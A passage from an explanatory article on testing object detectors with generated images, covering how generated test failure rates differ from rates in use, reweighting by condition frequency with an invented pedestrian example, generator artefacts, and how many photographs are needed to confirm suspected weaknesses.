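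The fact that generated images work well for training is weak evidence that they make a good test. Loiseau and colleagues used their pictures with painted-in elephants and bathtubs to train a model to flag unusual objects. Its score on real photographs rose from 78.4 to 84.9 with the pictures selected for realism and to 84.8 with all of them. Realism therefore made almost no difference in training, although it did matter when they used the pictures as a test. Pasting in objects cut out of COCO photographs worked just as well (85.3). Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which making training images more varied helped more than making them more realistic.

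### From a generated test to a failure rate in use

The tester decides how often each condition appears in a generated test, so the failure rate in the test would not be the failure rate in use, even if every label were right and every picture perfectly realistic. Suppose a tester generates 100 pictures of pedestrians in clear weather, 100 in fog and 100 at night, and runs two detectors on them. All the numbers here are invented, and the table gives them in percent.

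| Scene | Detector A misses | Detector B misses | Share of test pictures | Share of pedestrians met in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 | 8 | 33.3 | 80 |
| Fog | 20 | 10 | 33.3 | 2 |
| Night | 30 | 15 | 33.3 | 18 |

Over the whole test, detector A misses 17.3% of the pedestrians and detector B misses 11.0%. To estimate the rate in use, the tester has to weight the miss rate in each condition $c$ by how often the condition occurs:

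$$P(\text{miss})=\sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{miss}\mid c)$$

This gives 0.80 × 2% + 0.02 × 20% + 0.18 × 30% = 7.4% for detector A and 9.3% for detector B. A's rate is less than half its rate in the test, and A is now the better detector. A delivery company that drives mostly at night would need different weights and might prefer B.

Weighting corrects the mix of conditions but not the miss rates within each condition, which still come from generated pictures. If detector A missed 1%, 25% and 10% of pedestrians in real photographs of the three conditions, its true rate would be 3.1%, and 7.4% would be more than double that. Generated fog may also be much thicker than most real fog. If a search picked the prompts because they caused errors, the rates within each condition will be higher still.

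### Leads to check with a camera

Loiseau and colleagues recommend generated tests as a first step, to eliminate weak models before anyone pays to collect photographs. This is sensible because a mistake at that stage does little harm. Generated images can also cover dangerous or rare conditions, such as a flooded street, for which a tester may have no photographs.

A sceptic could object that such tests mostly measure the generator. Mao and colleagues avoided synthetic images in COCO-O because synthesis leaves artefacts and it was hard to vary an object's pose or shape. Newer generators can vary pose and shape much more easily, but they still leave artefacts. If Sato and colleagues had used only DALL-E 2, for example, they might have concluded that YOLOv5 has trouble with plain fire hydrants, although it detected most of those from the other two generators. Automated graders also misjudge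 some generators' pictures more often than others'.

Failure rates on generated images depend too much on the generator to carry over to photographs, but some of the failures do carry over. The classifier that Zhu and colleagues tested also did worse on photographs that matched the words associated with its failures on generated images. The closest evidence for detectors is that they tended to miss the real obstacle in scenes where they often missed generated ones.

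Hofmeijer and colleagues write that researchers have explored synthetic images much less for testing than for training. One way to make progress with little effort would be to take photographs to check each weakness that generated images suggest. If a generated test suggests that a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 30% at night, about 30 photographs of each kind would give an 80% chance of confirming a difference that large. Confirming a difference between 5% and 15% would take roughly 150 of each. It would help to run the same prompts through a second generator first, since a failure that disappears with a different generator is probably not worth photographing.
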